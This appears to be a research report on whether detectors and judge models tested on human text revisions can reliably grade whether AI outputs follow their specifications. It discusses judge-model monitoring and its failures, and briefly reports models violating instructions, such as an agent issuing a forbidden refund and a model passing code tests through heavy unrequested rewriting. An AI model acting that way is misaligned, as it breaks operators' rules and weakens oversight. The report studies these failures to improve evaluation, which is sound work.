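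The closest support comes from the FactCC results, in which classifiers trained on the human-written claims in MNLI and FEVER did far worse on model summaries than the one trained on rule-made errors. Kryściński and colleagues suggest that summarizers may make errors too specific to appear in datasets that people wrote. But they also point out that FactCC, unlike the other classifiers, was trained on the same kind of news articles it was tested on. Input length may explain much of the failure too, since models trained on human-written pairs did far better once Laban and colleagues split the articles into sentences. Also, neither MNLI nor FEVER consists of revisions.

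Other results count against the premise. The two detectors that did best on VitaminC in *TRUE* scored about 7 and 17 points lower on the mostly model-written sets. Goyal and Durrett's detectors scored about 20 points or more lower on CNN/Daily Mail and over 40 lower on XSum. The comparison is rough, because *TRUE* reports AUC and Goyal and Durrett report accuracy, but it does not suggest that human revisions are the worse guide.

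Where the errors came from may also be the wrong thing to compare. In Goyal and Durrett's tests, changing the kind of summary lowered accuracy much more than changing the model that wrote it. Their best detector trained on real XSum errors was at most 56% accurate on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, even though both sets contained spontaneous model errors. Within XSum, they could leave a summarizer's output out of the training data and still detect its errors about as well. For one model, accuracy was 85% either way.

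Transfer can also succeed when the source of the errors changes. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained on scientific peer reviews into which a language model had inserted errors. On 1,161 authentic reviews from a 2024 conference, the best detector found all 20 errors that annotators had identified. This is transfer from errors a model was asked to insert to errors reviewers made themselves, but the question here is transfer from human revisions to model output. Finding all 20 is also limited evidence, since a detector that catches 90% of errors would do so about one time in eight. The detector's false alarm rate was 22%, which implies roughly 250 false alarms alongside the 20 real errors, a precision of about 7%.

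The further premise is therefore unproven, and it is probably too crude to be useful. Whether a score carries over seems to depend on particular similarities between the texts, such as their length, how freely they are worded and the kinds of error they contain. A human edit may resemble a model's error in some of these ways and not in others. Without the premise, the conclusion that revisions provide no evidence is too strong. *TRUE* also counts against that conclusion, because detectors that did well on VitaminC tended to do well elsewhere. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody should treat an error rate measured on revisions as the error rate on model output without checking that the revisions and the output are alike in these ways.

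### Judge models without task training

Defenders of testing on revisions can reply that most of these failures involved detectors trained on the wrong examples. An off-the-shelf model prompted to judge whether two texts mean the same thing has not been trained on labelled pairs of revisions, so it cannot have overfit to the habits of Wikipedia editors from them.

This answers part of the objection, and it fits Aarnes and Setty's finding that training on rule-made changes made Qwen3-8B worse at real revisions. But a detector's accuracy can still depend on the cases even if it wasn't trained for the task. In Tang and colleagues' study, the prompted versions of ChatGPT scored about 16 points lower on the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries than on the oldest, a larger drop than the purpose-built detectors had. Fiedler's judge model was much better at marking one model's biology answers than another's.

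A judge can also be better at finding some errors than others without having learned this from a test set. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), prompted judges found most of the false findings that GPT-4.1 had inserted into radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked several. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that detection also varied across eight types of error inserted into the records of a medical agent's actions. Those judges needed to see the patient-record system's responses, because the agent's final answer could hide an error. Similarly, a judge that sees only a model's refusal to give a refund might approve it, even if the model had already issued the money.

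A prompted judge may also be tuned. Tang and colleagues found that changing the prompt could change ChatGPT's accuracy substantially. If the shop tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on revisions, it has fitted the judge to revisions, though less closely than training would. A judge may also have an advantage on Wikipedia revisions if it read Wikipedia during training. It may recognize an updated sales figure from memory, but it would have no memory of a private refund policy.

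Skipping task training can also make a detector worse. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observer models directly whether each answer contained unsupported content. The AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, far below that of classifiers trained on the same models' hidden states. The smallest model almost never answered yes. These observers had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to the much stronger judges available in late 2026. A strong enough judge would make few errors on either human revisions or a model's replies, so its score would carry over. But a near-perfect score on revisions cannot show that a judge is that strong, because the revisions may have been easier to judge than the model's replies.

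## Whether obeying an instruction is the same relation as preserving a meaning

Revisions may be easier to judge than a model's replies because having the same meaning as a clause is different from obeying it, as the reply about the sealed headphones showed. If so, a detector could be very good at judging whether two texts mean the same thing but poor at judging whether a reply obeys an instruction, even if one person had written all the texts.

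### Two definitions

The following formalization is this report's own. Let P(S, c) be the set of outputs that specification S permits in situation c. The situation includes the conversation so far and any facts the specification depends on, such as the purchase date and whether the customer opened the box.

- A revision from S to S′ is *material* if P(S, c) and P(S′, c) differ for at least one situation c. It is cosmetic if they are the same in every situation.
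- An output o *diverges materially* from S in situation c if o is not in P(S, c).

The edit that shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14 is material because the two versions permit different replies in at least one situation. If a customer brings back sealed headphones after 20 days, the old clause requires a refund and the new one does not allow it. The edit is material even though both versions permit the same replies to a customer who returns after a week. Schuster and colleagues define a factual edit in the same way, but with claims instead of situations.

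The first definition compares two rules across all situations, while the second compares a rule with one output in one situation. The reply "Your refund is on its way" complies with the clause if the box is sealed and breaks it if the box is open. The wording of the clause and the reply is the same in both cases, so a detector given only those two texts cannot label both correctly. Revision pairs avoid this problem because their labels do not depend on any one customer.

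Revisions can still be harder to judge in some respects. Changing "within 30 days" to "in under 30 days" matters only to a customer who comes back on day 30. To label that edit correctly, a detector has to find the one situation in which the two versions differ, whereas a detector that checks a reply is given the situation.

Some material revisions also don't correspond to any violation. Suppose the shop manager adds "Confirm every refund by email." The edit is material because the new version rules out refunds without an email. But a model that followed the new version would never break the original, which permits everything the new version does. A test set with many such edits would partly measure a skill that isn't needed to check whether a model followed its instructions.

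The closest published counterpart to P(S, c) comes from research on ambiguity. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, treat a policy's consequences as a set of verdicts on cases. To find difficult cases, they gave GPT-5 two policies at a time and asked for cases that comply with one and violate the other. In the notation above, such a case is a c that makes a revision material.

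Dong and colleagues wanted to measure how much readers disagree about what a policy permits. If x is the average verdict on a case, where 1 means "permitted" and 0 means "prohibited", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over the cases. They also built an artificial set of policies in which decisive-sounding wording led to disagreement and vague-sounding wording did not. A model that rated the policies' ambiguity from their text ranked them in nearly the reverse of their order by score. This shows that a reader can misjudge how a rule applies by attending to how it sounds, but not how common such failures are, because Dong and colleagues designed the set to produce them.

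Readers' disagreement also means that P(S, c) is often less definite than the notation suggests. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) treat the verdict as depending on an interpretive strategy as well as on the rule and the situation. For example, a rule to minimize harm might cover only physical harm, or also harm to someone's feelings and reputation. They had five models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

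People can often compare two versions of a document without settling what a vague term means. A reader can compare "Refunds are given within a reasonable time" with "We give refunds within a reasonable time" without deciding how long is reasonable, but must decide that to grade a refund that took six weeks.

### Whether a violation implies a revision

Defenders of testing on revisions can reasonably reply that an output that violates a specification is often one that an altered specification would have permitted. The reply "You opened the item, but you are within 30 days, so I have issued your refund" breaks the clause but complies with "Refunds are given within 30 days," so the model behaved as if someone had deleted the exception for opened items.

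In general, if an output is outside P(S, c) but inside P(S′, c), the two sets differ, so the revision from S to S′ is material by definition. For any output, some altered specification would permit it, so every violation implies at least one material revision. A detector could therefore write down the rule that a reply seems to follow and compare it with the actual rule, treating the two as a revision pair.

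Sometimes the implied revision actually happened. Chan cites a July 2025 incident in which an unauthorized change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Comparing the old and new prompts might have revealed the cause without anyone grading Grok's replies.

The trouble is that many alterations fit the same output. The reply about the opened item would also comply with each of these clauses:

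- "Refunds are given within 30 days unless the item was opened and damaged."
- "Refunds are given within 30 days unless the item was opened. Headphones are exempt from this exception."
- "Refunds are given within 60 days."

The detector has to infer which of these the model was following, if any. That inference affects how serious the problem looks, because the second alteration concerns one product and the third changes the terms for every customer. The model may also have applied the unaltered clause to the wrong facts, for example if it misread the order record and took the box to be sealed. The customer would still get a refund that the clause forbids, but comparing two versions of the clause would not reveal why.

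Compliant replies are also a problem, because they can fit altered specifications as well as the original. The reply about sealed, week-old headphones complies with the original clause, with the 14-day version and with the version that has no exception. A detector might infer the rule "Sealed items qualify for a refund within a week", find that it differs materially from the original clause, and flag a compliant reply. To avoid such false alarms, it would have to check whether the original clause permits the reply, which is the question the comparison was meant to answer. An altered clause can help to explain a violation only after the detector has established that there is one.

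The argument works best when a reply includes the reason for the decision. "You are within 30 days, so I have issued your refund" comes close to stating a rule, which a detector can compare with the clause. "Your refund is on its way" includes no reason, so the detector has no rule to compare.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied the related problem of inferring the principles behind people's choices between pairs of responses. They had language models propose the principles, and found that lists with quite different content could predict the choices equally well. Even a fixed list did not determine which response to choose, since a model applying the whole list at once picked the same response as a majority vote among the principles only 73% of the time. A detector that tries to infer a rule from a single reply has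 much less evidence than the whole datasets of choices used in this study.

### Restatements, derived texts and conduct

How far apart the two relations are depends on the form of the output.

| Form | Example | Likeness to a revision pair | What else the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "The shop gives refunds within 30 days." | Close: both texts are rules for the same cases | What the model was asked to restate |
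| Derived text | Code behind the returns page | Partial: both texts cover many cases, but in different forms | What a summary may omit, or what the code does when it runs |
| Conduct | "Your refund is on its way." | Slight: one text is a rule and the other applies it | The facts of the case and every other rule that bears on it |

A model's restatement of its instructions could itself serve as a specification, so it permits some outputs and forbids others in each situation. A detector can compare it with the original as it would compare an edited clause. A manager who deleted the last five words of the refund clause would produce much the same text as a model that forgot the exception. Evidence from revisions applies most directly to restatements of this kind.

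Summaries are less like revisions because they are allowed to leave things out, and which omissions matter depends on the readers. A detector that counted every lost detail as material, as the definition for revisions does, would flag nearly every summary of a long policy. If the definition allowed all omissions, the detector would miss the ones that matter, as SummaC does.

Like the clause, the program behind a returns page assigns an outcome to every combination of purchase date and packaging. A tester can run the program on each combination and compare the results with what the clause permits. This applies the definition of a material revision almost literally. A program that tests for "less than 30 days" would fail only on day 30. But the program and the clause share few words, so a detector that learned to compare similar English sentences may be of little use.

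A model's conduct is the least like a revision pair. It concerns one situation, seldom states a rule, and may consist of an action, such as a payment, that the model doesn't mention in its reply. It also has to satisfy the whole specification at once, whereas a revision pair usually contains one passage.

Obeying an instruction and preserving a meaning coincide in one special case, when a model is told to correct a draft's grammar without changing its meaning. Grammar aside, the model violates that instruction exactly when its edit is material. The draft and the output form a revision pair, so models given this instruction can be compared directly with human editors. The detector must, however, compare the output with the draft and not with the instruction.

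### How developers and auditors grade conduct

Current methods for grading conduct involve a good deal of work to determine what a specification requires in a given situation, a step that revision pairs leave out. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe published an evaluation for OpenAI's Model Spec that divides the document into 225 focus areas, each an important clause, and tests them with 596 short conversations. Each conversation has a rubric, a brief note on what compliance means in that case.

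In one example, a developer tells a bot called HaikuBot to answer only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. According to the rubric, only a response consisting of one haiku complies. Three haiku would satisfy the user's request but violate the developer's instruction, which takes priority. A love poem doesn't mean the same thing as an instruction about format, so comparing their meanings wouldn't show whether the response complies.

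Models helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. When the rubric-based grade for a hypothetical response differed from the human label, the team checked whether the mistake was in the rubric, the grading model's interpretation of it, or the label. The grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. It scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 is a pass.

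Guo and Wolfe note that the specification should in theory be enough for grading, but that adding a rubric made the grading more accurate. Part of the difficulty of grading conduct is therefore in applying a general document to a particular case, and people had already done some of that work in the rubrics. Guo and Wolfe don't report how often the grader agreed with the human labels. Their prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests and don't cover settings in which a model uses tools over many steps.

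OpenAI has since changed the document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that in the version of October 29, 2026, OpenAI asks models to understand what people intend and value rather than simply follow instructions literally. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* adds that OpenAI now discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and asks models to check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. These changes make obeying an instruction even less like preserving a meaning, because the permitted outputs now depend more on facts about people that may appear in neither the instruction nor the output. The same response could also have passed in March and fail under the new version.

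Auditors outside the companies also rely on judge models. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had one model write test prompts for each statement in a published specification, a second model answer them, and a third model judge whether each answer adhered to the statement. It kept 20 prompts per statement and tested 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The main measure was *three-way consistency*, the share of a model's answers that the same model, acting as judge, found to follow its developer's specification. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. A score could be too high if a model made the same mistake when answering and when judging. This is less of a worry because averaging the verdicts of judges from all three developers gave similar results, but judges from different developers can also share a mistake.

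In one such mistake, the judges marked several models non-compliant for answering a prompt with instructions for CPR. Under the relevant statement in OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it, since performing CPR would have helped prevent the harm. A detector that compares meanings very well could easily make the same error, because detailed instructions do not match a request for generic advice.

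Judges also disagree about such readings. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models the whole OpenAI specification and asked them to grade the same responses. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement among the three was 0.42, compared with 0.71 among the people who labelled claims in VitaminC. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the specification. The comparison with VitaminC is loose because it is between models and people, and because Zhang and colleagues' scenarios forced a choice between competing values.

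The number of rules also affects how consistently models judge compliance. If breaking any rule breaks the specification, then P(S, c) contains only the outputs that every rule permits, and judging an output against the whole specification should give the same verdict as judging it against each rule separately. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using six judge models, 500 scenarios and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification. The two methods disagreed in roughly 10–30% of scenarios when there were two rules and 40–80% when there were 57.

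The judges were usually more lenient when they saw all the rules together. In one scenario, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the model replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule separately, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

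Leniency may not explain all of the increase. If a judge had a false alarm rate of 1% per rule and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 44% of fully compliant replies at least once in 57 separate checks. Liao and colleagues' measure also cannot show which of two conflicting verdicts is right, since surrounding rules can legitimately narrow the rule being judged. Either way, a judge's accuracy on single passages is weak evidence of its accuracy when a whole document applies.

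Chan's analysis suggests that the available evidence of adherence cannot yet establish how accurately detectors judge conduct. Tests can miss how people really use a model, for instance in extremely long conversations, and some behaviours have no clear test. The safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers data destruction but includes no clear evaluation of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. When outsiders learn of an incident, they often cannot tell whether it was isolated.

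Chan asks developers to report results for every behaviour in their specifications, including results from ordinary use, but warns that the numbers may be hard to interpret. The difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little, and two developers' tests of the same behaviour may not be comparable. Pressure to publish good scores could also encourage developers to write vaguer specifications. A vaguer clause permits more outputs, so a model's score could rise even if its behaviour stayed the same.

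### Revising the policy while the conduct stays the same

Some recent experiments connect the two relations more directly by keeping the conduct fixed and changing the policy. A judge's verdict should stay the same after a cosmetic change, and after a material change it should differ exactly when the old and new policies disagree about the conduct.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this with records of AI agents' actions. For cosmetic changes, they altered a policy's grammar, substituted synonyms or moved exceptions to the front, and three annotators certified that the meaning was unchanged. For material changes, they replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one. The four main judges were small, inexpensive models of the kind often used for this work.

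The material changes altered 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. The cosmetic changes altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the team reran the same prompt. For three of the four judges, moving an exception had the largest effect. So rewriting the refund clause as "Unless the item was opened, refunds are given within 30 days" could change a reply's grade, even though the clause still requires the same thing.

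Weng and colleagues conclude that judges cannot distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones. That seems too strong, since the meaningful changes altered several times as many verdicts as the meaningless ones did. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also showed no excess verdict changes after cosmetic rewrites, so the problem may shrink as judges improve.

In other experiments, judges often failed to respond to material changes. *LPG* (2026) reports a test that removed only the rule an unsafe text had violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to check text against policies, did so in only 36%. Deleting a rule is an obvious material change, and a detector comparing the two lists of rules would have little trouble finding it.

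Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They measured how often 13 judges changed their verdicts, mostly on users' requests, when the safety policy changed. The judges largely kept to the idea of safety they had acquired in training, even when the policy contradicted it. Some of the policies reversed common safety norms, for example by declaring sexual content acceptable. This may be why the judges changed their verdicts less than those of Weng and colleagues, who only made a policy stricter or more lenient. A judge with firm expectations about returns might likewise grade replies by what shops usually do. Such expectations have much less chance to affect a comparison between two versions of a clause.

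Editing an instruction can also produce labelled violations. *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to replace one part of an instruction with a contradictory or parallel requirement while leaving the rest alone. An answer that obeyed the original will often break the variant. In those cases, one edit provides both a material revision of the instruction and an answer that violates it.

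None of these experiments asked the judges whether the two policies meant the same thing. If a judge recognized two versions as equivalent but still graded the same conduct differently under each, that would show that skill at recognizing preserved meaning does not guarantee skill at judging obedience. Researchers could look for such cases using the rewrites that Weng and colleagues' annotators already certified.

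## How much people and models change, and how often it matters

When a model's task is to edit a draft, its output can be compared directly with human revisions. Even then, a detector's score on human edits could be misleading, because models may change more of the text than people do, or a different share of their changes may matter.

### The same essays revised by students and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of human and model revisions. It uses essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits,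 correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. They ran each instruction with and without the expert's comments.

The first measurement of change used *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. In a plot of the essays before and after revision, those revised by students moved a short way in many different directions. Those revised by models moved further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that no student's essay occupied.

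A second measure compared how often each word appeared before and after revision. It is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and rises as the vocabulary changes. These are the values for revisions that drew on the expert's comments:

| Reviser | Instruction | Typical change in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Revise the essay | 0.2–0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | General revision | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Minimal edits | 0.57 |
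| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Minimal edits | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal edits | 0.62 |

The students also typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%.

The prompt for minimal edits told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which does not clearly ask for small changes. This makes the result less striking, and it may be why Claude changed more of the vocabulary under this prompt than in a general revision.

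The grammar instruction is a better test, and the models changed the text much less when they followed it. Without the expert's comments, the average shift in embeddings was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for "minimal" edits. Measured with a second embedding, the shift in grammar edits roughly tripled when the comments were added, perhaps because many of them asked for changes to the content.

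Even a grammar edit could change the meaning. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons." In its grammar edit, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and contradicts the conclusion it is meant to support. Claude also dropped "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues report that models often changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

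### Whether a large change is a change of meaning

Distance between embeddings reflects changes in both style and meaning, without separating them. Replacing "I think" with formal, impersonal prose could shift an essay's embedding some distance even if every claim stayed the same. The three models' preference for a similar style could also explain why their revisions moved in the same direction. The vocabulary measure has the same weakness, because a faithful paraphrase in new words would score high.

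Abdulhai and colleagues also have evidence about changes in meaning, from an experiment in which 100 people, 55 of whom could use GPT-4o mini, wrote about whether money leads to happiness. A judge model classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. But participants chose how much to rely on it, and the heavy users had it write much of their text. The experiment therefore suggests that models can shift a writer's position, but it doesn't show how often they do so when they edit a finished draft.

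Large changes can also leave meaning mostly intact. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing? (2026)*, models corrected machine translations either sentence by sentence or with the whole document as context. Switching between the two changed Llama 3 8B's wording a lot but hardly changed a quality score designed to reflect meaning. The paper concludes that most of the edits were equivalent rephrasings. However, similar scores don't guarantee the same meaning, since one wrong number in a long passage may barely affect them.

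### Whether stronger models edit less

The models that revised the essays were small and inexpensive, so stronger ones might change less. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested this on computer code in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair, and measured how much more than that each model changed.

Many strong models changed far more than they needed to. In one example, correcting a single line was enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 passed them by deleting five lines and adding 60. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the programs but did more than four times as much excess editing as Claude Opus 4.7. Within one family of coding models, excess editing was slightly higher in the 32-billion-parameter version than in the 14-billion-parameter version. Capability alone therefore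 doesn't keep edits small, although Claude's result shows that a strong model can make small edits.

Studies of other kinds of text point the same way:

- *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code (2026)* reports that frontier models asked to continue a developer's edits changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily. Some 71% of their errors consisted of undoing what the developer had just done.
- On scientific abstracts, *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing (2026)* found that models made wider edits than people, even when the prompt specified how much to change.
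- In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation (2026)*, human editors changed 52% of the segments in draft translations. Models editing human drafts changed 87–99%.

Based on these studies, a model asked to tidy a returns policy will probably change more of it than a shop manager would, at least without strict instructions. However, none of the studies tested a detector or used a specification as the text to be edited. Their tasks were short, and errors may build up when a model edits the same document many times.

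### Edit size as a cue

Schuster and colleagues found that edit distance partly indicates whether a human edit is material. Size works as a cue because people usually leave most of a text alone. In *Re3 (2024)*, a collection of revised documents, the number of sentence edits averaged 18% of the original's sentence count. Most edits are also small. Among the 5.2 million edits to scientific papers in *CASIMIR (2024)*, the average edit was 2.7 times as long as the median, so a minority of long edits stands out from many short ones.

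If a model rewrites every sentence, all the edits are large, and a detector that relies on edit size will flag many harmless paraphrases. Raising its threshold would reduce these false alarms but make the detector more likely to miss a change from 30 days to 14 in an otherwise untouched sentence. In a rewritten paragraph, the same change adds almost nothing to the amount of altered text, so the detector can't use size to distinguish that paragraph from a harmless rewrite.

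Heavy rewriting lowers precision even for a detector that ignores the size of a change. Suppose a returns policy has 100 sentences, and a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 15% checks each sentence that has changed. If a manager edits 18 sentences, one of them materially, the detector will raise two or three false alarms on the other 17. If a model rewrites all 100, again with one material change, the detector will raise about 15 false alarms on the other 99. The expected precision falls from about 25% to 5%.

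### What a low base rate does to precision

In that example, the extra rewriting lowered the base rate. The effect is just as strong when the detector checks whole replies. The next table applies the same illustrative error rates to 10,000 cases.

| Base rate | Material cases flagged | Cosmetic cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2,975 | 975 | 75% |
| 5% | 425 | 1,425 | 23% |
| 2% | 170 | 1,470 | 10% |

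The first row uses VitaminC's share of factual edits, which preselection had raised. Other collections of human edits have different base rates. The rate was 22% in Du and colleagues' collection, while *CASIMIR* classes 42% of its edits as changes to content. *CASIMIR* attributes its high figure partly to its source, which includes earlier drafts than a comparable collection does. A tester could therefore report quite different precision for the same detector by choosing a different collection.

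To reach 75% precision at a base rate of 2%, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6% with its sensitivity unchanged. Confirming a rate that low requires a large test. At that rate, 300 cosmetic pairs would produce only about two false alarms on average, too few to distinguish 0.6% from 1%.

The base rate also depends on whether a detector labels sentences or documents. If each rewritten sentence had a 1% chance of materially changing the meaning, independently of the others, then 63% of documents with 100 rewritten sentences would contain at least one material change. Models that rewrite more sentences per document than people do could therefore have a lower base rate per rewritten sentence but a higher one per document.

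### Class frequency in HalluScan

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) measured what happens when a threshold chosen on one population is applied to another with a very different base rate. Four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from each of three sets, and six detection methods scored the answers for likely errors. Cherif chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on one set and applied them to the others.

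The table shows the average F1 for thresholds chosen on Natural Questions. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA gave the same three scores. The last column, calculated from the error rates, gives the F1 of a detector that flags every answer.

| Question set | Wrong answers | F1 | F1 if every answer is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
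| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Cherif concludes that class frequency was the main influence on how well thresholds transferred between sets, and the last column supports this. Flagging everything would have scored higher than the transferred thresholds on both sets with many errors, even though the thresholds appear to transfer well between them. A high F1 on revisions with many material edits could be equally uninformative.

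Besides the base rate, detection performance also changed between datasets. One method asked a model the same question five times and measured how much the answers agreed. Its AUC, which the base rate doesn't affect, was 0.93 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. The 0.93 is uncertain because the ARC-Challenge answers included only five errors. *HalluScan* also tested detection of errors in question answering and didn't compare two versions of a text.

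### Whole reviews and single sentences in HalluPeer

A detector's precision can fall far when errors are rare. On genuine human reviews, the peer-review detector in *HalluPeer* flagged all 20 reviews that contained an error, but also 252 (22%) of the 1,141 that did not, so its precision, counted over whole reviews, was 7.4%.

On reviews from the same conference, some with inserted errors, the detector's precision had been 87%. Its other scores on those reviews imply that about half contained an error and that its false alarm rate was about 13%. If only the share of reviews with an error had changed, from 50% to 1.7%, precision would have dropped to about 10%. This lower base rate therefore explains most of the drop, and the higher false alarm rate explains most of the rest.

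In a separate check with a similar result, annotators examined 200 of the detector's flags in a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. Reviews from that conference average about 27 sentences, so 20 errors in 1,161 reviews would be roughly one sentence in 1,500.

Higher precision is possible. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without task training, found 17 of the 20 reviews with errors and raised three false alarms, for a precision of 85%. It missed three errors that the trained detector caught, but a person checking its flags would have read 20 reviews instead of 272. These figures are rough because only 20 reviews had errors. They also concern people's errors, so they show the effect of rarity but not how well either detector would find a model's errors.

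### What recalibration can and cannot repair

If revisions and model output differ only in their base rates, correcting for the difference needs no new labels. The share of outputs that the detector flags gives an estimate of the new base rate, by the formula used earlier to correct a judge's raw count. If the detector reports probabilities, a tester can adjust each one:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

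Suppose a detector calibrated on revisions in which 35% of changes are material gives a change an 80% chance of being material. If only 2% of changes were material, the same evidence would imply a 13% chance.

This correction assumes that sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same, but they did not in *HalluPeer*. The trained detector's false alarm rate on genuine reviews rose from about 13% to 22%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an untrained judge, the published scores imply that the rate fell from about 80% to 33%. Nobody could have predicted both changes from the base rate.

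Correcting for changes like these requires labelled examples of real model output. The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure because most ordinary output is harmless. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 500 replies would contain about 490 without a material divergence, enough to estimate a false alarm rate of around 15% to within about three percentage points. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the sample would contain only about ten replies with a material divergence. A detector with a true sensitivity of 60% would catch at least eight of ten about one time in six, so a poor detector could easily look good.

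Labelled output can also show that a threshold is badly placed, or even that scores run in the wrong direction. Three of the six methods in *HalluScan* gave higher error scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, and Cherif reversed those scores before comparing the methods.

Recalibration cannot restore a detector's ability to tell cases apart. If a detector relied entirely on edit size and a model rewrote everything to the same extent, recalibration could at best give every change the same probability, the base rate. Those probabilities would be accurate on average but useless for deciding which changes to check. Cherif found a milder case, in which the method with the best-calibrated scores after the reversal had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

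When the size cue fails, the shop could use a detector that doesn't depend on it or get the model to edit less. Zhu and colleagues found that asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced excess editing by a third on average, with reductions in all 50 combinations of model and settings they tried. The models also repaired slightly more programs. A similar instruction might bring a model's edits to a returns policy closer in size to a manager's, but the shop would still need to check whether the remaining changes altered the rules.

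## What an editor's intention contributes to the labels

Many revision datasets label edits by the editor's *intention* and don't directly record whether an edit changed a rule or a fact. *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey by Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), defines intention as the goal behind an edit and compares 24 schemes for classifying intentions. Many of these schemes separate goals that change the meaning from goals that preserve it, a division that goes back to a 1981 study of how students and experts revise.

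An edit can have effects that its editor didn't intend, so a detector's test results can depend on whether the labels describe the editor's intention or the edit's effect. A model may also depart from its instructions without any comparable goal.

### How annotators label intentions

Du and colleagues' IteraTeR dataset has four labels for cosmetic edits: fluency (correcting grammar), coherence (linking sentences better), clarity (making the text easier to understand) and style (expressing the writer's preferences, such as tone). A fifth label covers changes of meaning and a sixth covers edits that nobody could classify. Annotators first decided whether an edit added information that they couldn't infer from the original context. If it did, they did not label an intention. Raheja and Kumar explain that the team set these edits apart because it wanted to model how people improve a text, which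 it considered more practical than modelling changes of meaning.

In *Re3*, six master's students labelled 11,648 sentence edits from 314 scientific papers, with three people judging each edit. This dataset, Re3-Sci, has two labels for wording (grammar and clarity), two for content (fact or evidence, and claim) and one for everything else. Agreement was 0.40 on a trial set and rose to 0.78 after the students discussed their mistakes and received more training.

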